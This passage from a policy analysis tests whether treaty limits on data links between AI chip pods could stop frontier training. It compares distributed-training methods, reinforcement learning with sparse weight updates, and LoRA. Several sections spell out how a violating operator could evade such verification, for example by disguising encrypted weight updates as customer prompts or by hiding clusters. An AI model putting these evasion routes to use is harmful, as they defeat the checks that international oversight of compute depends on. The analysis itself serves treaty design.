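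| 1 megabyte a second | 13 times | 9 days |
| 1.4 megabytes a second | 9 times | 7 days |

An operator could stay within the stricter limit by compressing the text. Scher and Thiergart think tokens would probably compress to less than one bit each. At one bit each, the 72-chip unit's 720,000 tokens a second would need only 90 kilobytes a second. Compression this strong depends on predicting the text, which would take additional computing power.

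Smaller pods would also help, since halving the number of chips halves the token traffic but leaves the gradient as large as before. Scher and Thiergart suggest them for operators who serve at high speed. Shrinking the pod works only until it becomes too small to serve efficiently.

Separate limits for incoming and outgoing data could be stricter. A pod that only generates text with Llama sends out about 17 kilobytes a second. Capping the outgoing link at that speed would slow low-communication training by a factor of almost 800, because every pod must send its own gradients as well as receive those of others. Separate limits would help less with newer systems. In LMSYS's tests on a 72-chip rack, the chips generated text about half as fast as they processed input text, so the rack could send out 1.9 megabytes a second.

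Generating images takes much more bandwidth than generating text. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype, generating one image every two seconds caused peaks of 700 kilobytes a second. A full pod would produce many more images and would soon exceed either limit. Scher and Thiergart consider letting most pods accept images but produce only text, with closer oversight of the few that generate images or video.

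Sarbakysh and Moskvin would let an operator negotiate a higher threshold by showing that its service needs unusually high traffic. This is reasonable for a company that makes video, but it gives operators a reason to overstate their needs or design wasteful services.

### Loading a model through a slow link

Loading Llama into a pod would take 75 days at 125 kilobytes a second, but about 16 seconds at the fast setting of 400 gigabits a second. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose opening the fast link briefly, perhaps once every 48 hours.

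An operator could misuse this window to exchange gradients, but the windows would be too far apart to help much with known methods. At the pace of Llama's training, each pod would complete about 28,000 steps between windows. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's test of a low-communication method, the groups of chips exchanged updates every 500 steps.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin list several other solutions, including a limit on total traffic over a longer period. That limit would be much less safe if it were high enough to allow loading a model. Loading Llama's 810 gigabytes every 48 hours averages 4.7 megabytes a second, 37 times the standing limit. A violator who could use that allowance at any time could send 100 compressed gradients of 8.1 gigabytes each, one every 29 minutes, or about every 280 training steps, which is more often than in the prototype's test. A short window allows the same volume of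 data but forces the pods to train separately for two days at a time.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin point out that loading a model moves data in only one direction. Equipment that opened only the fast incoming link would let the operator load a model quickly, while each pod's gradients could still leave only through the slow outgoing link. They also suggest sending the weights first to a server that the inspectors trust, which would check that the pod is allowed to receive them. If the pod had its own disks, the operator could store several approved models there and switch between them, or reload one after a fault, without opening the fast link.

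### What one pod can train alone

No limit on outside links slows down training within a single pod. Meta got about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second from each H100, so a pod of 128 would reach 10^24 FLOP in:

10^24 ÷ (128 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 2 × 10^7 seconds, or 226 days

Reaching 10^24 FLOP takes fewer chips if they are newer. If each chip in a 72-chip rack did 10^15 useful operations a second, two and a half times as many as each of Meta's H100s, the rack would reach that total in about 161 days.

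| Training run | 128 H100s | 72-chip rack |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 226 days | 161 days |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash pretraining (2.5 × 10^24) | 1.5 years | 1.1 years |
| DeepSeek-V3 pretraining (3.3 × 10^24) | 2 years | 1.5 years |
| 10^26 FLOP | 62 years | 44 years |

Memory would hardly limit training on a pod of 128 H100s. At 16 bytes per weight, the training state of DeepSeek-V3 takes up 10.7 terabytes, slightly more than the pod's 10.2 terabytes of memory. DeepSeek stored part of this state at lower precision, which would bring it below the pod's capacity, not counting activations.

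A pod limit therefore works well against runs of 10^26 FLOP and badly against runs of a few times 10^24. An operator with a hundred pods could also train a hundred different models at once. It could not combine these runs into a larger one, but it could compare the designs and keep the best. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that developers use a significant share of their chips for experiments rather than final training runs. Much of that research could continue inside separate pods, and its results would help anyone who later escaped the limit.

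### The size cap as a treaty parameter

Scher and Thiergart chose 128 chips because Meta used groups of that size for most of Llama's pretraining, not because serving requires it. A treaty could instead derive the maximum size from the largest run that the parties would tolerate in one pod:

maximum chips = permitted FLOP ÷ (useful FLOP per second per chip × permitted time in seconds)

The table applies this formula to a one-year period. The last column assumes a future chip ten times as fast as Meta's H100s.

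| Permitted FLOP per pod per year | H100 (4 × 10^14 a second) | Newer chip (10^15) | Future chip (4 × 10^15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 79 | 32 | 8 |
| 10^25 | 792 | 317 | 79 |
| 10^26 | 7,922 | 3,169 | 792 |

Serving the largest open models efficiently takes about 40 to 150 chips. On today's chips, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would leave ample room for this, while 10^24 would conflict with some serving systems. A treaty aimed only at the largest training runs could therefore allow pods much bigger than 128 chips, if the parties accepted the smaller models those pods could train.

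The parties could also set a much smaller cap to restrict which models people can serve. Scher and Thiergart give the example of pods of four chips, which could not run Llama efficiently at full precision. Unlike an inference-only limit, such a cap would slow the use of existing large models.

A cap on the number of chips is easy to check, but it applies equally to very different chips. A Groq 3 rack, with 256 low-memory chips, would exceed a 128-chip cap even though it has too little memory to serve Llama at 8 bits. A manufacturer could also increase computing power without exceeding the cap by making each chip larger and faster.

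*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) uses H100-equivalents instead. Its draft agreement would require monitoring of any set of AI chips with a combined capacity above 16 H100s. This threshold does not limit how many chips an operator may link. At Meta's efficiency, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Pods capped at 16 H100s would be too small to serve the largest open models efficiently.

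One way to convert between chips is by total processing performance. The H20 scores 2,368, so a cap of 16 H100-equivalents would allow about 107 H20s or about 50 A100s. The 107 H20s could read their memory about eight times as fast as the 16 H100s, so they would generate much more text under the same cap. This is an advantage if the purpose is to permit serving, but a loophole if the parties also want to limit automated research or other heavy uses of inference.

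The conversion is only approximate, because TPP measures peak speed. Two chips with the same score can train at different speeds if one has slower memory or links. *An International Agreement* refers to "effective" computing capacity, which could account for such differences, but then the parties would have to agree on a test. They would also need to decide which chips count. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) raises the questions of whether to exempt consumer GPUs and which clusters of unprotected AI chips an international body should prohibit or merely require owners to report.

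A cap measured in H100-equivalents adjusts automatically for faster chips, but not for better training methods. Scher and Thiergart warn that the computing needed to reach a dangerous level of ability may fall over time. If new methods cut the operations needed for a given ability to a quarter, a cap of 128 H100s would have to fall to 32 H100-equivalents to give the same protection. If chips had also become twice as fast, 16 of them would reach that lower cap.

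Efficient serving might still be possible with so few chips if each had more memory or if developers made the models smaller. If not, no pod size would both permit efficient serving and block the training, and the parties would have to accept more expensive serving or inspect what the pods were doing.

The need to lower the cap over time also affects the choice of design. A fixed set is hard to shrink once sold, so the manufacturer would have to make it small enough at the start to stay within the cap for the life of the chips. Under the adjustable cap, chips periodically check the permitted number and reduce their connections when it falls. Operators of retrofitted pods could add more limiting equipment to divide each pod into smaller ones, although a system built into a single 72-chip rack might be hard to split.

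## Training large models over slow links

Ordinary data-parallel training would be impractically slow over the links that a strict interconnect limit would leave between pods. At 60 megabits a second, a typical upload speed for a home connection, pretraining a model like DeepSeek-V3 would take about 5,000 years, according to *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), a survey by Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. Yet several small companies have trained models with billions of weights over the internet. The third premise depends on how much further their methods can cut the traffic, and how much worse that would make the model.

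### Many steps between exchanges

Most of these methods build on DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training. Each group of chips holds a full copy of the model, as in data parallelism, but trains on its own for long stretches.

1. All groups start from the same weights.
2. Each group trains on its own text for a fixed number of steps, say 100, with an ordinary optimiser such as a version of Adam.
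3. Each group subtracts its new weights from the starting weights. The difference is as large as a gradient but sums up all 100 steps.
4. The groups average their differences.
5. A second optimiser applies the average to the starting weights. It also carries over part of the previous corrections, which works much better than averaging alone. Every group copies the result and begins again.

For M groups, the averaged update is:

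update = (1 ÷ M) × sum over all groups of (starting weights − weights after local training)

With 100 local steps, the groups exchange data a hundred times less often, but the copies drift apart between exchanges because each trains only on its own text.

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) found in *DiLoCo* that eight groups could train a model as well as with ordinary synchronisation while communicating 500 times less. Scher and Thiergart note that the model had only 150 million weights. They also cite a 2024 test by Jaghouar and colleagues of a model with 1.1 billion weights, which performed slightly worse than with ordinary training when there were 125 steps between exchanges, and worse still with 500.

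Later in 2024 the company Prime Intellect used DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens. Up to 14 servers, each with eight H100s, took part over the internet. They trained for about 38 minutes at a time, or 100 steps, and then spent 8.3 minutes exchanging updates in 8-bit form. The chips were therefore computing about 82 per cent of the time.

DiLoCo becomes less efficient as the number of groups grows. Using tables in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), Epoch AI estimated that going from one group to eight has the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If each further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 groups would need six times as much compute as a normal cluster for the same result, and the 128 pods of Meta's Llama run would need about 2.6 times as much.

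One cause is that different groups' updates point in almost unrelated directions, so they partly cancel when averaged. The average of 16 such updates is about a quarter as long as each one. Researchers at Google reduced this problem by averaging the lengths and directions separately. With 16 groups, the change raised a small model's average score on text tests from 52.7 to 54.5.

### Spreading the exchange over time

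Plain DiLoCo sends each update all at once, so over a speed-capped link all the chips would wait for the transfer to finish. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) introduced a version that divides the model into fragments and exchanges them at different times. The groups of chips keep training while a fragment is in transit and apply the averaged result a few steps later. The link then carries a steady flow, so only its average speed matters. According to Epoch AI, combining this method with 4-bit numbers and infrequent exchanges cuts the bandwidth needed about a hundredfold compared with ordinary data parallelism.

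Google's newest variant also lets groups train at different speeds. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a central program that collects fragments from whichever groups are ready, merges them and sends back the result. The merge gives more weight to groups that have processed more text, and a group that fails can rejoin later without stopping the others. In the experiments, groups exchanged each of 24 fragments with the central program once every 24 steps.

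The researchers trained a model with 5 billion weights on a trillion tokens, once in the ordinary way and once with eight decoupled groups. The ordinary model averaged 70.1 on text tests and 58.7 on image tests, and the decoupled one averaged 69.8 and 58.8. In runs on far fewer tokens, decoupled models with up to 9 billion weights also matched ordinary ones. In a separate run, Google DeepMind (2026) trained a 12-billion-weight model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second.

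These are the best controlled comparisons available, because the same team trained each model both ways. They are less reassuring for a developer who wants to link many pods. Performance stayed level from two groups to eight but fell slightly at 16, although the researchers expect a smaller drop for larger models trained on more text. The slowest link in the four-region run was also 2,000 times faster than Scher and Thiergart's limit of 1 megabit a second.

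Two features of the system would help someone trying to evade a limit. The central program runs on ordinary processors, so an agreement that tracked only AI chips would not cover the machine that joined the pods. The system can also add groups whenever spare chips become available. With a small model, the researchers started from four groups and rose to 16 for half of the total computing, to imitate a day-and-night cycle. This cut the training time by 38 per cent without harming the model. An operator could similarly add serving pods to a training run while customers were asleep.

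Google has a commercial reason to develop the method, because it makes large clusters more reliable. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year, splitting the chips into eight decoupled groups kept the cluster doing useful work 88 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for ordinary training that can adapt to failures. Developers would therefore want better low-communication methods even if nobody planned to break a treaty, and the research bans in some treaty proposals would limit this commercial benefit.

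### Compressing the updates

Besides exchanging updates less often, groups can make each update smaller, most simply by rounding its numbers. When Google's researchers rounded the updates of a 2-billion-weight model from 16 bits to 4, the model's prediction error on new text rose by only 0.09 per cent. It rose by 32 per cent at 2 bits and by 83 per cent at 1 bit, which they considered unacceptable.

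Another way is to send only the largest numbers in an update. Each group stores what it left out and adds it to the next update, so small corrections accumulate until they are large enough to send. This technique, error feedback, allows much stronger compression than rounding alone. In 2023 Wang and colleagues combined both kinds of compression to shrink gradients by a factor of 117 without hurting performance, but only in fine-tuning.

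Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, applied the combination to pretraining. Their company, Covenant AI, trained a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could take part, and an average of about 17 participants contributed to each update. They trained for 30 steps between exchanges. From every block of 4,096 numbers, each participant sent the 64 largest, using 2 bits for the value and 12 for its position. Compared with sending every number at 16 bits, this shrinks an update by:

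(4,096 × 16 bits) ÷ (64 × 14 bits) ≈ 73 times

Lidin and colleagues give the figure as 146 because they compare with 32-bit numbers. Since the exchange happens only once every 30 steps, the method sends about 2,200 times less data in total than a 16-bit exchange in every step. Google's model failed with 2-bit updates, but it was trained without error feedback, which probably explains much of the difference.

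The participants computed for 20 minutes and then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates, so the chips were busy for 94.5 per cent of the time. Lidin and colleagues assume links with at most 110 megabits a second for uploads and 500 for downloads, but at those speeds the exchange would take longer than 70 seconds. Each participant had to upload about 2 gigabytes, which would take 143 seconds, and downloading the updates of 19 others would take about ten minutes. The 94.5 per cent figure may therefore depend on faster links than the ones stated.

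The finished model performs about as well as older models of its size trained on ordinary clusters. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 67.1, while K2, a 65-billion-weight model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, scored 65.5. K2 did better on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, by 82.9 to 80.6. The two models learned from different text, and nobody has trained the same 72-billion-weight model on an ordinary cluster, so these scores don't show how much the slow links hurt performance. When progress stalled late in training, the team restored it by applying the averaged updates more cautiously.

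An earlier attempt went less well. Nous Research trained Consilience, a model with 40 billion weights, using a method that exchanges compressed updates at every step. When Lidin and colleagues tested a version from its first run, it scored 24.2 on MMLU, about the same as guessing at random among four answers.

### Splitting the model instead of copying it

DiLoCo requires each group to hold the whole model, whereas in pipeline parallelism each participant holds only some of the layers. In 2023 Ryabinin and colleagues described SWARM, a pipeline that can redirect work when a participant slows down or drops out. They efficiently trained models with about a billion weights over 500-megabit-per-second links.

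Pipelines work better over slow links when models are larger. Doubling the length of an activation doubles the traffic per token but quadruples the calculations in a layer, so the chips spend more time calculating for every byte they send. Pluralis Research also found a way to shrink activations up to a hundredfold by forcing them to vary in only a limited number of directions. In *Agora* (2026), the company reports training a model with 8.6 billion weights on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. About 330 machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards, contributed over the internet, joining and leaving during the run.

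Another way to divide the work is to train different experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different machines, so that no machine has to train the full model. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) describes using this method to train a 2-billion-weight model over the internet on 16 separate graphics cards with 48 gigabytes of memory each. The method cut communication by up to a third compared with earlier decentralised methods, a much smaller reduction than compression achieves.

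Scher and Thiergart tested their limit against a pipeline with an example. Suppose an operator claims to be serving customers with 128 pods of 128 H100s each, but is actually using the pods as successive stages of one very deep model. The designers have kept the activations short, at 5,000 numbers of two bytes each. At 125 kilobytes a second, a pod could pass on:

125,000 bytes a second ÷ (5,000 × 2 bytes) = 12.5 tokens a second

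Pods in the middle of the pipeline also have to send corrections back, which would roughly halve this rate. Even if compression made the pipeline a hundred times faster, it would process only 1,250 tokens a second, about 1/2,000 of the rate in Llama's training. Pluralis has since reported roughly hundredfold compression, though on a much smaller model.

The slowdown looks smaller when measured in FLOP, as a treaty would probably do. If each pod held as many weights as Llama, every token would need 128 times as much arithmetic, so the cluster would perform operations at about one-sixteenth the rate of Llama's cluster. But most of that arithmetic would be wasted, because the model would have some 50 trillion weights and train on only about 39 billion tokens a year. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Arranging the pods in several shorter pipelines would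 let the operator process more text, but the pipelines would have to average their gradients, which would bring back the traffic the operator was trying to avoid.

### How far these runs are from the frontier

The table estimates each run's training compute as six operations per weight per token. The last column compares this estimate with the 10^26-operation threshold in the revoked US reporting rule.

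| Run | Weights (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | FLOP | How many times larger 10^26 is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 | 1 | 6 × 10^22 | 1,700 |
| Consilience | 40 | 1.2 | 2.9 × 10^23 | 350 |
| Google's decoupled model | 5 | 1 | 3 × 10^22 | 3,300 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 | 1.1 | 4.8 × 10^23 | 210 |
| Pluralis-8B (*Agora*) | 8.6 | 0.5 | 2.6 × 10^22 | 3,900 |

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet were about 1,000 times smaller than those for the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. Internet training had been growing about 20 times a year, compared with 5 times for frontier training, and would catch up in five and a half years if both trends held. Epoch AI doubts that they will, and does not expect today's networks to reach the frontier this decade. It estimates that these networks could grow by another 30 to 3,000 times,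 based on volunteer computing projects and the equipment behind Bitcoin.

That forecast is less reassuring for an interconnect limit than it seems, because Epoch AI expects internet projects to run short of chips and is optimistic that bandwidth will not stop them. A state that broke a treaty would already have the chips in its serving fleet. Distance would not stop it either. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* illustrates a single training run spread over a dozen large sites thousands of kilometres apart. However, the state's links would be much slower than those of the internet projects. Scher and Thiergart's limit allows a pod of 128 chips less than a hundredth of the upload speed that Lidin and colleagues assumed for a participant with eight chips.

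### What present methods could do under a limit

Scher and Thiergart allow 13.1 megabytes a second for low-communication training of Llama, a figure that combines two reductions in traffic, each by a factor of 100. They took the first from DiLoCo, which suggested that groups can train for at least 100 steps between exchanges, and the second from the compression that Wang and colleagues achieved in fine-tuning. On the same assumptions, each pod training DeepSeek-R1 would send and receive 13.4 gigabytes every 1,000 seconds, or 13.4 megabytes a second. Nobody has tested this, so any slowdown calculated from these figures rests on an assumption.

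Multiplying the two savings may overstate how much a violator could save. Scher and Thiergart call this calculation imprecise, partly because the compression figure comes from fine-tuning. Among the pretraining runs described here, Covenant-72B has the largest combined saving, at 2,200 times, about a fifth of the 10,000 times they assume. Compression also works less well for the data the central server sends back. If each group sends a different small selection of numbers, the average of 20 groups can contain up to 20 times as many, so the server would have to compress it again and lose more detail. The estimate also ignores the penalty for training many copies.

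But 2,200 is not an upper limit. Covenant AI designed its method for ordinary internet connections and kept its chips busy almost all the time, so it had little reason to cut the traffic further. A treaty limit of 1 megabit a second would give a state reason to do so.

The next table shows how much three limits would slow DeepSeek-R1's training, depending on the saving. A 100-megabit internet connection carries 12.5 megabytes a second. The last row is hypothetical.

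| Saving in traffic | 125 kilobytes a second | 1 megabyte a second | 12.5 megabytes a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 times (INTELLECT-1) | 5,400 times slower | 670 times | 54 times |
| 2,200 times (Covenant-72B) | 490 times | 61 times | 5 times |
| 10,000 times (Scher and Thiergart's assumption) | 107 times | 13 times | about 1 |
| 100,000 times | 11 times | 1.3 times | none |

A state could not simply buy its way out of such a slowdown, as it could with H20s. Every pod has to send an update of the same size through its own slow link, however many other pods there are. More pods would let the state process more text between exchanges, but beyond some point the extra text adds little to each update. Epoch AI calculates that DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took about 235,000 steps. With an exchange every 100 steps, that makes 2,350 exchanges of 13.4 gigabytes each:

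2,350 × 13.4 gigabytes ÷ 1 megabyte a second ≈ 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, or one year

At 125 kilobytes a second, the pretraining would take eight years. A single pod of 128 H100s could do it in about two years with no outside link, so under the stricter limit the state would gain nothing by joining pods. The same is nearly true of larger runs. Llama's 128 pods, slowed by a factor of 105, would together do the work of 1.2 pods, and the efficiency lost by using many copies would cancel that small advantage. Under the looser limit, they would do the work of about ten pods.

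These results are sensitive to the number of local steps. If groups could train for 500 steps between exchanges without harming a model as large as DeepSeek-V3, the run would take 73 days at 1 megabyte per second and 1.6 years at 125 kilobytes per second. The evidence for 500 steps comes from models thousands of times smaller, and it was already weaker at 1.1 billion weights.

A limit of 125 kilobytes a second per pod would therefore still prevent frontier training with present methods, even on generous assumptions about the violator. A limit of one megabyte a second would still make a run of 10^26 operations take six or seven years at Llama's pace, but it leaves little margin and would permit smaller runs. A limit near ordinary internet speed would fail if the assumed 10,000-fold saving proved achievable. A limit loose enough to let KV caches leave the pod is already too loose to prevent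 frontier training. Sending out even DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's small cache would take about 640 megabytes a second for a 72-chip unit, ten times what training DeepSeek-R1 would need with Covenant-72B's saving.

Scher and Thiergart think better methods are unlikely to entirely close the gap in data volume between gradients and tokens, though they expect that limits may have to change over time. Sarbakysh and Moskvin, whose prototype detected a simple DiLoCo run, warn that further advances may allow training below the limits. There is little room to tighten the limits, because the tokens of a fast serving unit already need about a megabyte a second unless the operator compresses them.

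Cutting traffic about 100,000-fold would defeat the looser limit. One way to do this is to take 1,000 local steps between exchanges and compress the updates a hundredfold. The same cut would reduce the slowdown under the stricter limit to about 11-fold, and a millionfold cut would remove it. A test would count against the premise only if it achieved such a cut on a model with at least tens of billions of weights, spread over dozens of pods, and matched the loss of an ordinary run on the same text. Covenant-72B would need to cut its traffic another 45-fold to reach 100,000-fold.

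## Reinforcement learning and other training that is mostly inference

An interconnect limit strict enough to stop frontier pretraining would still fail if developers could gain dangerous new abilities in other ways. Reinforcement learning is the main challenge to the fourth premise. Developers use it to turn pretrained models into reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, and most of the work is generating text, which an interconnect limit is designed to allow.

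### One step of reinforcement learning

Prime Intellect, which trained INTELLECT-1, has also documented a reinforcement-learning run over the internet. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, started from QwQ-32B, an existing reasoning model with 32 billion weights. Outside contributors' chips generated text while a central cluster updated the model. Each step had four stages:

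1. The generators took 256 mathematics and programming problems and wrote 16 attempts at each. Engineers call these attempts rollouts.
2. A program gave an attempt one point if the answer was correct or the code passed all its tests, and none otherwise. It also subtracted a small penalty for missing the requested length.
3. The central cluster compared each attempt with the others at the same problem and calculated gradients that made the better ones more likely. It updated the weights eight times, using 512 attempts each time.
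4. The cluster sent the new weights to every generator.

The generators therefore send only tokens and receive problems, which are also tokens, and weights. Gradients pass only between the chips of the central cluster. Weights make up by far most of the data sent between the cluster and the generators. Even if all 4,096 attempts had reached the maximum length of about 32,000 tokens, they would have totaled about 260 megabytes at two bytes per token, compared with 62 gigabytes for the weights. Delivering the weights to all the generators took 14 minutes on average.

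### The share of generation and the age of the weights

Generation took about 4.5 times as much computing as the updates, or 82 per cent of the total. Jaghouar and colleagues expect this share to grow. If all 16 attempts at a problem get the same score, the model learns nothing from comparing them, so generation has to continue until enough problems have mixed results. Harder tasks produce fewer successes, so they need more attempts.

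Reinforcement learning's share of a frontier model's total training is harder to establish, because developers rarely publish it. Training after pretraining and context extension took only 0.2 per cent of DeepSeek-V3's GPU-hours, but DeepSeek built that model before reasoning models became common. It is also unclear from INTELLECT-2 how much reinforcement learning can improve a model's abilities. INTELLECT-2 scored 78.8 on a 2024 mathematics competition, up from 76.6 for QwQ-32B, the model it was trained from, and did slightly worse at following instructions. However, QwQ-32B had already had extensive reinforcement learning, which left less room for improvement.

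The generators don't need the newest weights, so they can keep working with old ones while new ones arrive. In a test by Jaghouar and colleagues, a model with 1.5 billion weights learned just as well when the attempts came from weights up to four steps old. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) cites a recommended maximum of eight steps, counting every weight update as a step.

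### Sending new weights through a slow link

DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion weights take up 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each. Sending them into a pod would take:

671 gigabytes ÷ 1 megabyte a second ≈ 7.8 days

671 gigabytes ÷ 125 kilobytes a second ≈ 62 days

The pod could meanwhile send out its attempts as easily as it sends text to customers, so an interconnect limit slows the delivery of weights but barely affects generation.

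In Miahi and Belilovsky's experiments, small models finished learning a set of mathematics problems within 400 updates. At 1 megabyte a second, sending the pods a full copy of DeepSeek-R1 after each of 400 updates would take eight and a half years. Sending a copy after every fourth update would shorten the run to about two years and keep the generators' weights at most eight updates old. Under the stricter limit, the same schedule would take 17 years.

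But a full copy is unnecessary, because each update changes very few of the weights that the generators use. This is due to the same rounding that makes low-precision training difficult. Reinforcement learning typically moves a weight by about 0.000003 at a time, because larger steps make training unstable. A weight of 0.01 must move by roughly 0.00004 before its 16-bit version changes. Smaller changes accumulate in the central cluster's 32-bit copy until they are large enough to change the 16-bit version. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99 per cent of the 16-bit weights did not change from one update to the next, in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights.

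The cluster can therefore send just the positions and new values of the changed weights, and the generators can rebuild the full set exactly. In a live run over the internet with 7-billion-weight models, this reduced each delivery from 14 gigabytes to 108 megabytes, a factor of about 130. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar saving of about a hundredfold. *ROSE* (2026) gives a less favourable figure, reporting only that more than 95 per cent of the differences are zero. It adds that such sparsity is uncommon in conventional training, so pretraining would benefit much less.

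The saving also appears in much larger models. Fireworks AI's *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think* reports that a full copy of the model takes 1,024 gibibytes (just over a terabyte), while the average update takes 20.3 gibibytes, or about 2 per cent of that. The company sells this service and has an interest in making it look easy, but the saving it reports is smaller than the one for small models. The table applies both figures to DeepSeek-R1, assuming a delivery after every training update.

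| Each delivery | At 1 megabyte a second | At 125 kilobytes a second | 400 updates at the two speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy (671 gigabytes) | 7.8 days | 62 days | 8.5 years; 68 years |
| 2 per cent (13 gigabytes) | 3.7 hours | 30 hours | 2 months; 16 months |
| 1 per cent (6.7 gigabytes) | 1.9 hours | 15 hours | 1 month; 8 months |

A frontier run might need many more than 400 updates. The percentages also come from 16-bit weights, though Fireworks AI reports that even fewer weights change at lower precision. With these caveats, a limit of 1 megabyte a second would barely hinder reinforcement learning, and the stricter limit would slow it without making it impractical. Adding pods does not make deliveries take longer, because each pod receives the same update through its own link.

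Companies already train this way for commercial reasons. Cursor, which makes programming software, trained its model Composer 2 using generators in the United States and Europe. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the training cluster uploaded compressed differences to ordinary cloud storage after every step, and each group of generators downloaded them without a direct link to the cluster. Fireworks AI, which ran the generation, says that training and customer traffic shared the same pool of GPUs. An inspector of such a pool would see chips doing real inference, some for customers and some for training.

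### What the weight-loading window allows

Scher and Thiergart's fast link, opened perhaps once every 48 hours for loading models, would be of little use for pretraining but suits reinforcement learning much better. At 400 gigabits a second, a full copy of DeepSeek-R1 takes 13 seconds to arrive. If the updating chips made eight updates between windows, the generators' weights would stay within the recommended age, and 400 updates would take:

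(400 ÷ 8) × 2 days = 100 days

This needs no compression, and the result is the same however slow the link is between windows. The generators would have two days to write attempts for eight updates. They could use the time to work on harder problems or make more attempts at each one, though extra attempts would eventually help less.

Opening the window only for incoming data would hold back the gradients of pretraining, but it would not help here, because a generating pod takes in large amounts of data and sends out only text.

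If the window opened once a month, the same 400 updates would take about four years. Operators would have to plan model changes further ahead, but this would be a modest burden if each pod could keep several approved models on its own disks. The trusted server that Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest for checking incoming weights could also block full copies of an altered model. Neither measure would stop small updates from arriving through the slow link, because encrypted weight changes could be disguised as customers' prompts.

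### Small added weights and model-written text

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, reduces the traffic without relying on rounding. It is the best-known way to make the adapters that adjust a finished model. The original table of weights, W, stays fixed, and training changes only two thin tables, A and B:

W′ = W + A × B

Many of the tables in Llama 3.1 405B have 16,384 rows and 16,384 columns, or 268 million weights each. If A has 16 columns and B has 16 rows, together they have 524,288 weights, or 1/512 as many. At that ratio throughout the model, the added weights would take up 1.6 gigabytes at 16 bits each. A pod could receive them in 26 minutes at 1 megabyte a second, or in three and a half hours at 125 kilobytes a second.

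The gradients shrink by the same factor. On Scher and Thiergart's assumptions, this would cut the traffic of low-communication training for Llama from 13.1 megabytes to about 26 kilobytes a second per pod, which is a fifth of their limit. Compression and infrequent exchange might work less well on tables this small, but an agreement should still not rely on an interconnect limit to prevent many pods from jointly fine-tuning an existing model with LoRA. LoRA is less suited to pretraining, because its thin tables can make only limited changes to a model. Sarbakysh and Moskvin list LoRA pretraining among the methods that researchers still need to test.

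Developers can also have one model write the text on which they train another. At the speeds in Scher and Thiergart's Llama figures, 128 pods would generate about 32 trillion tokens a year, as many as DeepSeek used to pretrain V4-Flash. Each pod would send out only 17 kilobytes a second, so the limit would not restrict the writing. It would still restrict the training, because a pod of 128 H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10^24 operations a year and the operator could not easily combine it with other pods. Better text might produce a more capable model from the same number of operations, but that gain in efficiency would weaken any limit on computing power.

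Longer reasoning raises a model's abilities without further training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability that needs 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might need only 10^24 in one that makes many attempts or reasons at length. These figures are illustrative, not measured. If they were right for some dangerous capability, a single pod could do the necessary training in under eight months.

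### Limiting the chips that update the weights

Both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's reports on interconnect limits concede much of this problem. Scher and Thiergart write that the limits would not prevent the inference needed to create training data, and might become ineffective if updating the weights came to require less communication between pods than serving does. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say that the mechanism "may not be effective" against reinforcement learning and LoRA. They leave open whether reinforcement learning under such a limit could make models significantly more capable.

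A defender of the limits can reply that somebody still has to update the weights. Fireworks AI, while arguing that generators can be anywhere, says that the updating chips need "dense, tightly coupled hardware". If they had to stay within one pod of 128 H100s, that pod could supply about 1.6 × 10^24 operations of updating a year. With INTELLECT-2's ratio, the whole run would amount to:

1.6 × 10^24 × (1 + 4.5) ≈ 9 × 10^24 FLOP a year

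This is five and a half times what the pod could do alone, but still well below 10^26. Reaching 10^26 within a year would require about 60 times as much generation as updating. The reply therefore holds fairly well for today's methods but weakens as generation takes a larger share.

Joining several updating pods is harder than supplying the generators. Miahi and Belilovsky trained models with four updating groups that exchanged compressed corrections after every eight local updates. They could not wait much longer between exchanges, because the generators' weights would have been too old. For a 7-billion-weight model, each group sent 1.77 gigabytes per exchange. At the same rate per weight, DeepSeek-R1 would need about 156 gigabytes. The exchanges for 400 updates would then take at least three months at 1 megabyte a second and two years at 125 kilobytes a second, so the stricter limit would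 still considerably constrain updating across pods.

It is weaker if the updating chips are in a hidden cluster with ordinary fast links. A thousand hidden H100s could perform about 1.3 × 10^25 operations a year by themselves, or support a run of about 7 × 10^25 operations if declared serving pods generated text for them. The declared pods would do most of the computing, and inspectors would have to find the smaller part done by the hidden cluster.

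Restrictions on the chip itself have a similar weakness. If loading new weights were delayed by an hour, pretraining would be hopeless, but a run of 400 reinforcement-learning updates would take only 17 days longer. A chip with one model built in could not receive the updates unless it accepted adapters.

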